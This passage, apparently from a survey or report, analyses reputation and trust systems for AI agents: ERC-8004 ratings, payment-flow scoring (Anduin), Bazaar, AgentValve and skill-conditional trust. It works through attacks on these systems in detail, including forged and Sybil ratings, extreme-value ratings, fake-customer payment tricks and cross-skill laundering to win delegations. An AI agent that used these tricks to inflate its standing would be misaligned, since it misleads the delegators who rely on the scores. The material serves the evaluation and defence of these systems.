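The standard defines three registries, each a program that runs on the blockchain:

- The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and a transferable token. The token links to a registration file with the agent's name, description and services, such as an A2A agent or an MCP server. The owner can also leave the link empty.
- The *reputation registry* stores ratings.
- The *validation registry* is for independent checks. For example, a validator that has put money at stake could repeat a job and record whether the result was right.

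Suppose the importer's agent has hired a translator from the registry and wants to rate it. The rating would contain the translator's number, the rater's blockchain address, a value such as 85, and up to two tags of the rater's choice, such as "quality" and "legal". It can also link to a file with details of the task and proof of payment. The rater can later revoke the rating, which marks it as withdrawn without deleting it. Anyone can attach a reply, for instance to show that the translator gave a refund.

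The only rule the registry enforces against false ratings is that an agent's owner and approved operators can't rate the agent. Anyone else can, whether or not they have hired it, so the owner can get around the rule by rating the agent from a new wallet.

An earlier version of the specification, which Ethereum published in late 2025, required scores to lie between 0 and 100 and required a provider to sign a permission before a client could rate it. The deployed registry has neither rule. The permission would have stopped strangers from attacking a provider's score, but a provider could also have withheld it from clients it expected to complain. An owner could still have given permission to its own fake clients, as the specification acknowledged.

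The registry can average an agent's ratings, but the caller must list the raters to include. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the documentation for one copy of the registry, says this requirement is meant to reduce the risk from fake raters. The registry doesn't calculate an official score. Its designers left it to others to decide which raters to trust and how to turn their ratings into a score.

### Most registered agents offer no service

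In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BNB below) and Base blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
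| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid registration file that declared at least one service. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a registration file, compared with 37% on Base. Most agents on BNB had a valid file, but owners had often copied the text. One description of a trading agent appeared 49,187 times, almost always on BNB.

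A declared service may not work, so the share of usable agents is probably lower still. ASPERN, a commercial tracker of agent finance, sent requests to 2,088 hosts on 30 November 2026, and only 613 responded.

On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file, so clients could not have found their services through the registry.

### Values that can't be compared

Xiong and colleagues tested the ratings against four conditions that a trustworthy score should meet. The first is that all the values in an average measure the same thing on the same scale.

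Values in the registry have no fixed meaning, because raters can use them to record anything. In SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, for example, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560 both appear as the value 560. A low number is good for response time and bad for revenue, but a plain average treats them alike. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100, nearly all of them revenue figures.

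Averaging only the ratings with the same tag doesn't fully solve this. The middle half of the 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum ranged from 4 to 86, apparently because some raters used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. All 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" on Base were 0.

Xiong and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between agents' scores on different blockchains. If the scores measured quality, agents that scored well on one blockchain should tend to score well on another. The correlation was 0.05 for 159 agents rated on both BNB and Base, and 0.14 for 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base. The BNB comparison is a weak test because nearly all those agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB, which left little variation to compare. Scores that close together also wouldn't help a delegator choose between agents.

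### How one rating can set the average

The second condition is that a few dishonest raters can't control the score. A plain average fails this condition when the values have no sensible limit.

Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, so they add up to nm. After one more rating, v, the mean is (nm + v)/(n + 1). An attacker who wants the mean to be t sets this equal to t and solves for v:

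v = (n + 1)t − nm

If a translator has 40 ratings that average 90, a rival can reduce the average to 20 by submitting a single rating of 41 × 20 − 40 × 90, or −2,780. A translator with ten ratings that average 30 can also raise its own average to 95 by submitting a single rating of 745 from a second wallet.

Honest ratings can't dilute this attack, because the attacker can submit a more extreme rating, and the registry accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero.

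If the registry limited values to between 0 and 100, the attacker would need several ratings. To raise the mean from m to t takes

n(t − m) / (100 − t)

ratings of 100, rounded up. A translator with 40 ratings that average 80 would need 40 forged ones to reach 90. But few agents have that many ratings. Xiong and colleagues looked at tags that seemed to use a hundred-point scale and calculated that the median agent on each blockchain could reach 90 with a single rating of 100. Between 68% and 88% of agents could do it with five or fewer.

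The limit also gives good providers little protection from rivals. Five ratings of 0 are enough to pull the average of 40 ratings down from 90 to 80, because 0 is much further from 90 than 100 is.

### Ratings without a transaction

The third condition is that each rating reflects a real interaction, but almost no ratings included evidence of one. Proof of payment and a link to a task were both missing from 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base, and 100% on BNB.

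A client might have done business with an agent without attaching evidence to a rating, so Xiong and colleagues also checked the raters' payment histories on Base. They looked for any payment of the type used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay per request. Only 6.2% of raters had ever made one, and those raters wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

The 5% figure may be too high, because the test counted a payment to anyone, even if the rater had never paid the agent it rated. It may also be too low, because the test could not distinguish a client that paid by another method or used a free service from one that never dealt with the agent. But the true share of ratings with a real job behind them would have to be many times higher than 5% before a delegator could rely on a typical rating.

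### What a forged rating costs

The fourth condition is that manipulating a score costs more than the attacker can gain. In ERC-8004, the only unavoidable cost is the blockchain's transaction fee. The table shows the median fee for one rating and the resulting cost of the 43 forged ratings that lifted a bad provider above an honest one in the Beta example.

| | Ethereum | BNB | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
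| One rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| 43 ratings | $2.37 | $0.18 | $0.12 |

The median agent needs one forged rating to reach 90, so the first row also shows the median attack cost. An attacker who wants 43 separate raters pays slightly more to fund their wallets. But the registry also accepts repeated ratings from the same address, and one rater on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

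Xiong and colleagues estimated that, among agents on Base with at least one traceable payment, the median agent had received $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of a forged rating. The mean was $16.74. Both figures leave out payments through escrow and into shared wallets, so the agents may have earned more.

Winning customers seems an unlikely motive for most of the forgery, because so little money is at stake. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found a pattern of registrations consistent with "airdrop farming", in which people open many accounts to collect free tokens. Some raters may be doing the same. If so, the current data show how cheap manipulation is, but not how hard attackers will try once agents handle larger sums.

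### Tracing the raters' money

A new wallet normally can't submit a rating until someone sends it money for the fee. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for fake raters:

1. For each rater, they found the account that first sent it money.
2. They traced that account's own first funder, and so on back to the start of the chain.
3. They put raters whose chains began at the same account into one group, even if the raters were active on different blockchains.
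4. They flagged the raters in these groups as Sybils and recalculated every agent's score without them.

| | Ethereum | BNB | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with a flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

If the test is right, a delegator on Base has no independent rating for about seven in eight of the rated agents.

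Some agents had both flagged and unflagged ratings. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised these agents' scores by a median of 11 points. The effect was largest for agents that offered a service, as one would expect if owners were promoting their own agents. On BNB, the flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference, so self-promotion can't be the whole explanation.

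Xiong and colleagues also found that on BNB, one account had funded 20 wallets that wrote 21,863 ratings, or 74% of all ratings on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of these wallets' ratings were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine wallets with a common funder rated the same three agents 90 times, usually at 100.

### Could honest raters fail the test?

Two raters who share a funder may still be different people. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from the same wallet. Tracing the chain further back makes false matches more likely, because it also groups two strangers if each got money from a friend who used the same exchange.

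Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders, but they describe no filter for exchanges in the main text or appendices. An exchange's withdrawal wallet is often an ordinary account, which this exclusion would not remove.

Services that help people set up agents could cause the same error. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. If a platform like this also gives each customer a little money for fees, the test would count all its customers as one person. The study shows that platforms hand out identities, but not whether they also fund the wallets.

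The payment data add to the doubt. On Base, 770 ratings cited a payment, and the test flagged the raters who left 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared payment is no evidence of whether a rating is genuine, because raters can enter any data they like. But 669 of the 770 cited a code that matched a real payment, almost always into one marketplace's escrow account, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings cited real payments. The raters may have copied other people's payment codes or bought from their own agents, or they may be real customers whose wallets the marketplace funded.

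The test can also miss fakes. In the study's detailed example from Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then stopped all activity. These are almost certainly fakes, but the test leaves out wallets with this kind of funder.

The BNB result is the most convincing, because 20 wallets with the same funder wrote most of the ratings, and that funder being an exchange would not easily explain their repetitive scores. The 90.6% for Base is less certain. Running the same test on ordinary wallets that have never rated an agent would be a useful check. If it also put most of those into groups, the high figures would be much weaker evidence.

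Some flagged raters may be honest. A monitoring service might publish automatic test results from several wallets, and common tags such as "reachable" suggest that some do. A delegator should still count all of that service's ratings as one opinion.

### The designers' reply

The designers maintain that they never meant the raw average to be a score. In their first draft, De Rossi and colleagues already expected most scoring to happen outside the blockchain. The specification warns that averages over all raters are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and it leaves tags open so that developers can record many kinds of data. CryptoSlate compares the registry to a shared stream of events from which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can each compute their own scores.

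A delegator can defend against the single-rating attack by averaging only the ratings from a list of raters it trusts, so that a stranger's −2,780 has no effect. But someone has to make the list, and the importer's agent doesn't know any of the raters. Xiong and colleagues point out that the expected reputation systems for raters don't exist yet. Companies that compute their own scores have to start from the same ratings. One of them, Helixa, publishes a score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base, which helps only the delegators that use Helixa.

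Some developers may also skip the filtering. A guide from Monad, another blockchain with a copy of the registry, includes sample code for a trust score. The code gives 70% weight to the average of the ten most recent ratings and 30% to the average of the older ones. It doesn't filter by rater or tag, so one recent rating of 1,000 would raise an agent's score by roughly 65 points.

A list of trusted raters would also make those raters' wallets worth stealing. Quicknode (2026) notes that a thief with a wallet's private key can submit ratings from its address.

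### Six recommendations

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

1. Define one test for whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it from search results.
2. Give each tag a fixed unit, range and direction, and create a single tag for overall ratings.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean (which drops the most extreme values), and limit each rater's influence.
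4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Until this is practical, show how many of an agent's ratings have such evidence.
5. Make influence cost more when more money is at stake, for example by requiring a deposit from raters or by weighting ratings by the payments behind them.
6. Group raters by funder or verified identity and limit the influence of each group. Extend the ban on self-rating to all wallets in the owner's group.

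They leave testing these changes to future work. The first two seem easy to justify, since they would remove a lot of meaningless data while placing little burden on honest users.

The third, using the median, would stop a single extreme rating from moving a well-rated agent's score far. But a median, like a majority filter, works only when most ratings are honest, and flagged raters wrote more than 90% of the ratings on BNB and Base. It also doesn't help when an agent has only one rating, because the median is then that rating.

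The fourth makes forging ratings more expensive, but an owner can hire its own agent through a second wallet and get the payment back, minus fees. The fifth, a deposit for raters, requires someone to decide which ratings were false.

The sixth would carry errors in the funding test into the scores. If an exchange counted as one funder, thousands of its honest customers would share the influence of a single group. The registry could exempt exchanges, but attackers would then fund their fake raters by withdrawing from exchanges. Verified identities avoid this problem but require the checks described in the previous section.

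### Growth since May

The registry has grown quickly since Xiong and colleagues collected their data, although the counts differ. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 238,206 identities on BNB around August, 62% of the total by its count. ASPERN's counts are the most recent.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Registrations | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, three blockchains | 13 May | 173,473 | 155,300 |
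| *The Web4 Agent Economy* | August | about 387,000 | about 527,000 |
| *Web3 x AI Agents*, 16 blockchains | 1 September | 530,266 | – |
| ASPERN | 21 October | 941,317 | 735,701 |
| ASPERN | 1 December | 2,358,039 | 911,582 |

These figures are an unreliable measure of growth. *The Web4 Agent Economy* found 11,705 ratings on BNB, fewer than the 29,444 that Xiong and colleagues had found there in May. Nobody can delete a rating, so the two studies must have counted differently. ASPERN also changed the label on its registration count between October and December, so part of the increase in that count may come from a new method.

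According to the tracker ASPERN, ten addresses had written 42% of all ratings in October and 34% in December. This drop does not seem to reflect a wider range of opinions, because nearly all the newly rated agents had a single rater. The number of rated agents rose by about 144,000 over the same period, and the number with exactly one rater rose by about 143,000. By December, 92% of all rated agents had only one rater.

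OB-David's independent study, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found a similar pattern on Ethereum. In data up to 9 June, 89% of agents with any client had only one, and about 95% of all agents were inactive. Registered agents rarely rated each other, and most ratings came from ordinary accounts, which could belong to people or software. The registry's data therefore can't yet show how well LLM agents rate one another.

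The validation registry still seems to be missing. Xiong and colleagues found no copy in use by May on the three blockchains they studied. Quicknode's *Indexer status* listed it as not deployed on the blockchain Abstract in April, and Monad's guide says it is coming soon. The blockchain 0G adopted the standard in June but deployed only the identity and reputation registries, according to 0G Labs' *0G Now Supports ERC-8004, the Trustless Agents Standard* (2026). Chain.Love's documentation says the validation rules are still under discussion with developers of secure hardware.

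The designers intended ratings for low-stakes tasks such as ordering a pizza, and stronger checks for high-stakes ones. But an agent delegating a supply contract through ERC-8004 today can use only the ratings.

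## Anduin: ratings computed from payments

In November 2026, Circle Research, part of the company that issues the digital dollar USDC, published *Anduin*, which proposes computing reputations from payments that agents have already made. Nobody has to write a rating, post a deposit or prove an identity. Paying an independent business costs more than forging a rating in the ERC-8004 registry, which requires only a small transaction fee.

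### How x402 payments work

The payments come from x402, the pay-per-request protocol, which takes its name from the web's long-unused "402 Payment Required" code. According to Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that developed x402, a typical purchase works like this:

1. The buyer's agent asks a server for something, such as a legal glossary entry.
2. The server replies with a price and the address to pay.
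3. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request.
4. A *facilitator*, a company that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf, checks the payment.
5. The server does the work.
6. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and the server delivers the result.

The blockchain records who paid whom and how much, but not whether the result was any good, because the buyer pays before seeing it.

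### From payments to scores

Anduin links each buyer (the delegator) to every provider it has paid in the last 90 days and labels the link with the total amount. To rate a provider that the buyer has never used, it looks at payments to that provider from other customers of the buyer's existing providers. For example, if the importer's agent pays a legal glossary service, and other customers of that service also pay a certain translator, Anduin treats their payments to the translator as evidence in the translator's favour.

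The strength of that evidence depends on *maximum flow*. If each link is a pipe that can carry at most the amount on its label, the maximum flow is the most that can travel from the buyer to the translator at once.

In the example from the paper, recast here as a translation job, the importer's agent has paid the glossary $4. Customer X has paid $8 to the glossary and $8 to the translator, and customer Y has paid $1 to each. The researchers propose three scoring rules:

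- The *maximum-flow rule* gives the translator a score of 4. Everything has to pass through the $4 pipe between the importer's agent and the glossary, so X's larger payments make no difference.
- The *sum rule* gives each customer a separate copy of that $4 pipe. X can then carry $4 and Y can carry $1, for a score of 5.
- The *amplified rule* multiplies the $4 pipe by the number of customers who have paid both the glossary and the translator, and lets them share it. With two such customers the pipe carries $8, all of which can go through X, so the score is 8.

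With several existing providers, the sum rule for a buyer b and a candidate q is

score = Σ_c min( Σ_p min(w_bp, w_cp), w_cq )

where p runs over the buyer's existing providers, c runs over their other customers, and w is the amount that one party has paid another.

The maximum-flow rule is the simplest, but it gives the same rating to all candidates that reach the limit set by the buyer's own spending. In the paper's tests, it produced ties for 78% of buyers. The other two rules rate a candidate higher for having several independent customers.

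### Why extra identities don't help

The central theorem concerns an attacker that wants to promote its own provider to a particular buyer. It makes two assumptions:

- The attacker can create any number of buyers and providers and move money between them, paying only transaction fees.
- The attacker doesn't control any provider that the buyer already pays.

Let m be the total that the attacker's identities have paid to the buyer's existing providers. By the theorem, the attacker's provider can't score more than m under any of the three rules, however many identities the attacker creates.

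The proof uses a *cut*, a set of pipes whose removal would disconnect the start from the end. No flow can be larger than the total capacity of a cut, because all the flow has to pass through the cut.

If the attacker's provider is a translator with no honest customers, every route to it from the importer's agent must go through the glossary and then one of the attacker's fake customers. The pipes between the glossary and the fakes form a cut, and their total capacity is m, the amount the fakes have paid the glossary. The fakes can "pay" the translator millions, since the money stays with the attacker, but those pipes lie beyond the cut and can't increase the flow through it.

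The amplified rule enlarges only the pipe from the importer's agent to the glossary. That pipe isn't part of this cut, so the limit still holds. Under the sum rule, each fake adds at most what it has paid the glossary, so the total is again at most m.

To match the honest translator's score of 8, the attacker must therefore pay the glossary at least $8. A single fake that pays $8 scores only 4 under the amplified rule, because the first pipe still carries $4. Two fakes that pay $4 each score 8, and splitting the same $8 among a thousand fakes doesn't raise the score further. The copying attack that defeats symmetric scores also fails here.

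### Accuracy and attack cost

The researchers collected 66.1 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, made on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. The median payment was one cent. They computed scores from the 90 days before 21 June and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days.

Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 paid anyone in the next 30 days. The test could use only the 813 of these who tried an established provider that was new to them. They had an average of 381 candidate providers each, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time.

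The researchers added a new provider with no customers and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to raise it in all 813 buyers' rankings.

| Rule | Actual next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-five place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $138 |
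| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 |

The amplified rule is about as accurate as counting shared customers, but buying first place costs an attacker 23 times as much. The gap between the two accuracies, 22.8% and 23.2%, amounts to about three buyers. The amplified rule's accuracy rises to 23.6% when the links use the logarithm of the amount paid, which reduces the influence of large payments, but the researchers didn't measure attack costs for that version.

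The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. But a delegator that compares several candidates may hire one that isn't ranked first, and an attacker can get into everyone's top five for a fifth as much. It can also target a single buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place in its ranking costs $291 under the amplified rule. Counting shared customers again does much worse, since first place then costs $1.86.

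The researchers calculated these costs by assuming that every payment costs the attacker $0.017 in fees, and they added the same amount to each payment's weight in the scores. But Coinbase covers the network fees on payments through its facilitator, and after 1,000 free transactions a month it charges $0.001 each. If someone else pays the fee, a one-cent purchase costs the attacker one cent but counts as 2.7 cents, so the attacker could buy the same score for little more than a third of the price. Counting only the dollars paid would remove this discount, and it lowers the amplified rule's accuracy only slightly, to 22.5%.

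### Attacks outside the theorem

The proof relies on the attacker's provider having no honest customers, although the paper doesn't list this among its assumptions. The proof therefore doesn't cover a translator that does good work for a while and then starts cheating. Anduin also has no way to record a complaint. If the translator takes $5,000 from a client and delivers nothing, the blockchain still records the payment, which can raise the translator's score with other buyers.

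Honest customers also make the amplified rule much easier to manipulate. Suppose the translator has only one customer, X, who is honest and has paid $8 to both the glossary and the translator. The score is 4. The translator's owner then creates a fake customer that pays one cent to each. The rule now counts two shared customers and doubles the first pipe to $8, all of which can flow through X. The score rises from 4 to 8 for a one-cent payment to the glossary. Under the sum rule, the same trick raises the score by only one cent. The researchers' attack tests missed this weakness because the provider they added had no customers.

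An attacker can also get around the assumption that it controls none of the buyer's existing providers. It could set up a useful dictionary service and sell the importer's agent one lookup for a cent. A thousand fakes could then pay the dictionary and the attacker's translator, and all the money would stay with the attacker. The translator would score $10 under both the sum and amplified rules. The maximum-flow rule would limit the score to the one cent that the importer's agent has paid the dictionary, but it is the least accurate of the three rules.

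Even when the theorem applies, the attacker's net loss can be less than m. An attacker that pays the glossary $8 also gets $8 worth of glossary entries. A dishonest translation company might need those entries anyway, in which case the reputation costs it nothing extra.

### What a payment says about quality

The accuracy figures measure how well Anduin predicts which provider a buyer will choose next. Buyers may choose a provider because it is popular, cheap or the default in their software, so a rule that predicts those choices could still recommend bad translators.

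Repeat business would be better evidence of satisfaction, but 51% of the links between buyers and providers represent a single payment. A buyer who paid once may have needed only one job or may have been disappointed. The researchers also tried counting the different days on which a buyer had paid a provider. This gave the best accuracy, 25.5% with the amplified rule, and seems closer to a measure of quality because it rewards providers whose customers come back. Forging it takes time as well as money, so the researchers didn't estimate the attack's cost in dollars.

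It is also unclear how many x402 payments come from real customers. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments on the Base blockchain up to June 2026 and found that 21% were provably circular, mostly wallets paying themselves. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets, and only 15% reached anyone outside such a group. They caution that a linked group isn't necessarily fraudulent, because a company that manages wallets for its customers can produce the same pattern.

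The Anduin researchers removed payments from a wallet to itself, but they don't describe a filter for groups of linked wallets. A closed group can't do much harm to an outside buyer's ratings, because no chain of payments leads from the buyer into the group. It could affect the accuracy test, though, because some of the 813 buyers might be scripts whose operator decided in advance whom they would pay next.

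Ling and colleagues also found that the 40 largest recipients on Base had almost no payers in common, and the typical pair shared none. Anduin needs shared payers to connect a buyer to new providers. There were enough for the 813 test buyers, whose next provider was on the candidate list 91% of the time, but these buyers were unusually active.

Like PathRank, Anduin offers a buyer no ratings until it has some history, and the researchers suggest that a new buyer start from a curated list. After one payment, the buyer has ratings only for providers that share a customer with the one it paid.

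Anduin also needs individual payments to stay visible. Coinbase now offers settlement in which one blockchain transaction can cover thousands of payments, and a Circle service combines many small payments and records only the net amounts. If these methods spread, the public record may no longer show who paid whom, and only the companies that process the payments could compute the scores.

### Bazaar: a limit on each sale

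Researchers used maximum flow against marketplace fraud long before x402. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) describes a system for sites such as eBay that decides whether a sale is too risky. The system links any two users who have traded successfully and labels the link with the value of their trades. When someone wants to buy, the site computes the maximum flow between buyer and seller. If the flow is lower than the price, the site flags the sale and can block it or require escrow.

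Unlike Anduin, Bazaar responds to complaints. During a sale, it puts an amount equal to the price on hold along the paths between buyer and seller, so that the seller can't use the same trust for another sale. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

- After positive feedback, the site releases the hold and adds a direct link between buyer and seller worth the price of the sale.
- After neutral feedback or none, it only releases the hold.
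- After negative feedback, it permanently removes the amount on hold.

A group of cheats can therefore never steal more than the value of their successful trades with honest users. The translator from the first section did forty €20 jobs and then took €5,000 for work it never delivered. Those jobs give it links worth €800, so Bazaar would flag the €5,000 order. The translator could still steal up to €800 through smaller orders, but each theft would reduce the amount it could steal afterwards. Trading with its own fake accounts wouldn't raise the limit.

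Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of eBay data from the UK, with about 8.9 million pieces of feedback. It wrongly flagged 1% to 5% of good sales, depending on the category. These rates cover only users with at least five trades, because someone with a single trade often has no path to anyone else. They also estimated that Bazaar would have flagged £164,792 worth of sales that ended in negative feedback, or 36% of the total. Some of the buyers who left that feedback may have just changed their minds.

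Newcomers can borrow links from friends who vouch for them, or get links by putting money in escrow. If a newcomer cheats, the friends lose some of their own links or the newcomer loses the money.

### AgentValve: the same limit without an operator

Bazaar needs a company that sees every trade and runs the calculation. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) replaces that company with a program on a blockchain. The buyer finds a set of paths to the provider and submits them with the payment. The program checks that the paths have enough unused trust, puts that amount on hold and transfers the money, all in one step. It then handles feedback much as Bazaar does.

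At any moment, honest agents can lose no more to dishonest ones than the total trust on the links from the honest group to the dishonest group. In the tests, adding 10,000 fake identities did not change this limit. Under two simpler policies that based spending limits on a provider's total ratings or sales, the possible loss grew 10,000-fold.

AgentValve lets newcomers join through *TrustRoots*, a set of agents that it assumes are honest. A new provider can pay a non-refundable fee to receive an equal amount of trust from a TrustRoot, so a cheat has to pay $100 before it can steal $100 this way. A new buyer can make its first payment through a TrustRoot, so the importer's agent could hire a translator straight away if a TrustRoot already trusts that translator enough.

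Dishonest buyers are also a threat, because negative feedback destroys trust between the honest agents along the path. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by restricting the length of paths. If a path can have at most ten links, each dollar that an attacker has paid to honest providers can destroy at most $9 of trust between honest agents. As with Anduin, the attacker may have received useful services for that dollar.

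The system currently works much less well for agents than Bazaar did for eBay users. The researchers built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions between late January and early August 2026 and tried to route 100 payments through it. For 44 of them, there wasn't enough trust between buyer and provider, even if payments could use any number of paths of any length. With the loosest limits on paths that the researchers tested, 50 of the 100 payments went through. In artificial networks with more links per agent, nearly all went through.

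AgentValve is also expensive for small purchases. Approving a payment to a provider that the buyer directly trusts costs between $0.04 and $0.21, while the median x402 payment is $0.01. The cost matters less for larger purchases, such as a translated contract.

A more serious problem for the importer is that AgentValve limits what honest agents can lose at one time but not over the years. If a buyer doesn't report a bad job before the deadline, the program treats the silence as neutral feedback and releases the trust, so the provider can cheat again. The importer's agent can't read Portuguese legal language well enough to know when to complain. If it mistakes a bad translation for a good one and leaves positive feedback, the translator's limit goes up.

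## Separate scores for separate skills

Most of the scoring rules described so far give each provider one score for all tasks, which causes trouble when agents are good at different things. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) compared 14 LLM agents on AppWorld, a large test environment with nine simulated everyday apps (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026, *AppWorld-UL*). A program checks whether the agent has completed each task. Each agent combined a language model with a scaffold, the software that plans its steps and calls its tools.

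On 168 tasks across seven apps, the best agent depended on the app. The best agent for phone tasks ran on GPT-4 Turbo, while the best for payments and the best for music both ran on GPT-4o but with different scaffolds. A delegator that always hired the best overall agent would have averaged 0.743 out of 1. Hiring the best agent for each app would have raised the average to 0.784, and hiring the best agent for each task, which is possible only in hindsight, would have raised it to 0.933.

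Xia and Wang call a score that depends on the skill *skill-conditional trust*.

### Borrowing evidence from related skills

Splitting a record by skill leaves less evidence for each score. A provider with 30 jobs in ten skills has only about three per skill. Xia and Wang therefore also count results from related skills, at a reduced weight β between 0 and 1. The estimate of an agent's ability at a skill is

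(sum of w × n × o) / (sum of w × n)

where both sums run over all skills, n is the agent's number of results in a skill, and o is its average score there. The weight w is 1 for the skill in question, β for related skills and 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose an agent has done two phone tasks with an average of 0.5 and 20 note-taking tasks with an average of 0.9. If β is 0.1, the 20 note-taking results count as much as two phone results, so the phone estimate is (2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9)/4, or 0.7. If β were 0, the estimate would be 0.5. If every weight were 1, the formula would again give a single overall score.

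*Routing regret* measures how much ability a delegator loses by relying on a set of estimates to choose agents. For each skill, the regret is the true ability of the best available agent minus that of the agent the delegator picks, and the overall score is the average across skills. If the delegator picks a phone agent with an ability of 0.6 when the best has 0.9, and picks the best agent for payments, its routing regret is (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15.

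Xia and Wang then simulated 12 agents with four skills. When the agents were very different and had one result per skill, borrowing reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107. With more results per skill, separate scores worked as well without borrowing. When the agents were similar, one overall score was good enough. Borrowing between unrelated skills made the choices slightly worse. A β of 0.1 gave nearly all the benefit, so they used that value afterward.

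### A test that needs only existing logs

Before switching to separate scores, a delegator can check whether they would have helped in the past. The Conditional Information Value Test compares the three choices above: the best overall agent, the best agent per skill and the best agent per task. A log passes if three conditions hold:

- Choosing per task beats the best overall agent by at least 0.05.
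- Choosing per skill beats it by at least 0.03.
- The same agent isn't best at every skill.

The 14 agents passed the test, with a gain of 0.041 from choosing an agent for each skill. Xia and Wang also ran the test on three subsets of the tasks, grouped by difficulty, and on a separate set of harder tasks.

| Tasks | Tasks per skill | Correlation between skills | Gain from choosing per skill | Passes? |
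|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 3 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.059 | Yes |
| Difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 | Yes |
| Difficulty 2 | 12 | 0.62 | 0.089 | Yes |
| All standard tasks | 24 | 0.79 | 0.041 | Yes |
| Harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 | No |

They conclude that the gain shrinks when skills are more strongly correlated, because the same agents then tend to be good at everything.

Chance could produce a similar table. The test picks the best agent for each skill and then scores it on the same tasks, so an agent that was merely lucky looks like a specialist. With 24 pass-or-fail tasks, a measured success rate is typically off by about ten percentage points, which is more than the gain the test is meant to detect. Luck matters less with more tasks, and the two largest sets show the smallest gains. Random error also lowers the measured correlation between skills, so chance could account for both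 columns. A delegator can reduce this problem by using half the log to choose the agents and the other half to score them.

Evidence from newer models is stronger. *Agent-as-a-Router* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine coding skills and found that five of them were best at one or more skills. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, but it scored 25.4% on algorithm design, where GLM-5 scored 47.2%. Choosing the best model for each skill based on 7,080 tasks gave an average score of 47.5% on 2,919 other tasks, compared with 43.8% for always using Opus.

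Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models the same 294 questions twice and counted only answers that were right both times. The best single model got 245, and choosing one model for each of seven task types got 266. Choosing the best model for every question would have got 274, so most of the possible gain came from knowing the type of task. Lee chose and scored the models on the same questions, which inflates the result. Across ten reasonable ways of scoring, five different models ranked as the best single model.

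### One easy success is enough

Borrowing lets a provider earn a top score in a skill it doesn't have. Suppose an attacker completes one note-taking task perfectly and never attempts a phone task. Its phone estimate is

(β × 1 × 1) / (β × 1) = 1

for any β above zero. The attacker has no phone results to set against the borrowed one, so β cancels. More note-taking doesn't change anything either, because the number of results cancels in the same way.

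Xia and Wang tried this *cross-skill laundering* on the AppWorld agents. They chose note-taking and phone tasks because the two skills have a correlation of 0.86 and the paper's test recommends scoring them separately, with a gain of 0.19. The attacker ranked first for phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. This figure appears to cover phone tasks alone. The best agents for each app averaged 0.784, so even a useless agent could hardly lose 0.94 on average across all skills.

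In this attack, a program checked every result and every record is true, so no rater has to lie. Reputation milking also relies on true records, but a milking provider could do the larger job and chooses to cheat, whereas a launderer may be unable to do the target task at all. Online shops have a similar problem, which *ReputationPro (2013)* calls context imbalance. Sellers can build a reputation on one kind of product and use it to sell another.

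The attacker also distorts the log test. Its only result is perfect, so its overall score is 1, the highest of any agent, and it becomes the single agent that the test compares separate scores against. The measured gain for the note-taking and phone pair drops from 0.19 to −0.06, which suggests that the delegator should return to one overall score. But the attacker would then win every kind of task.

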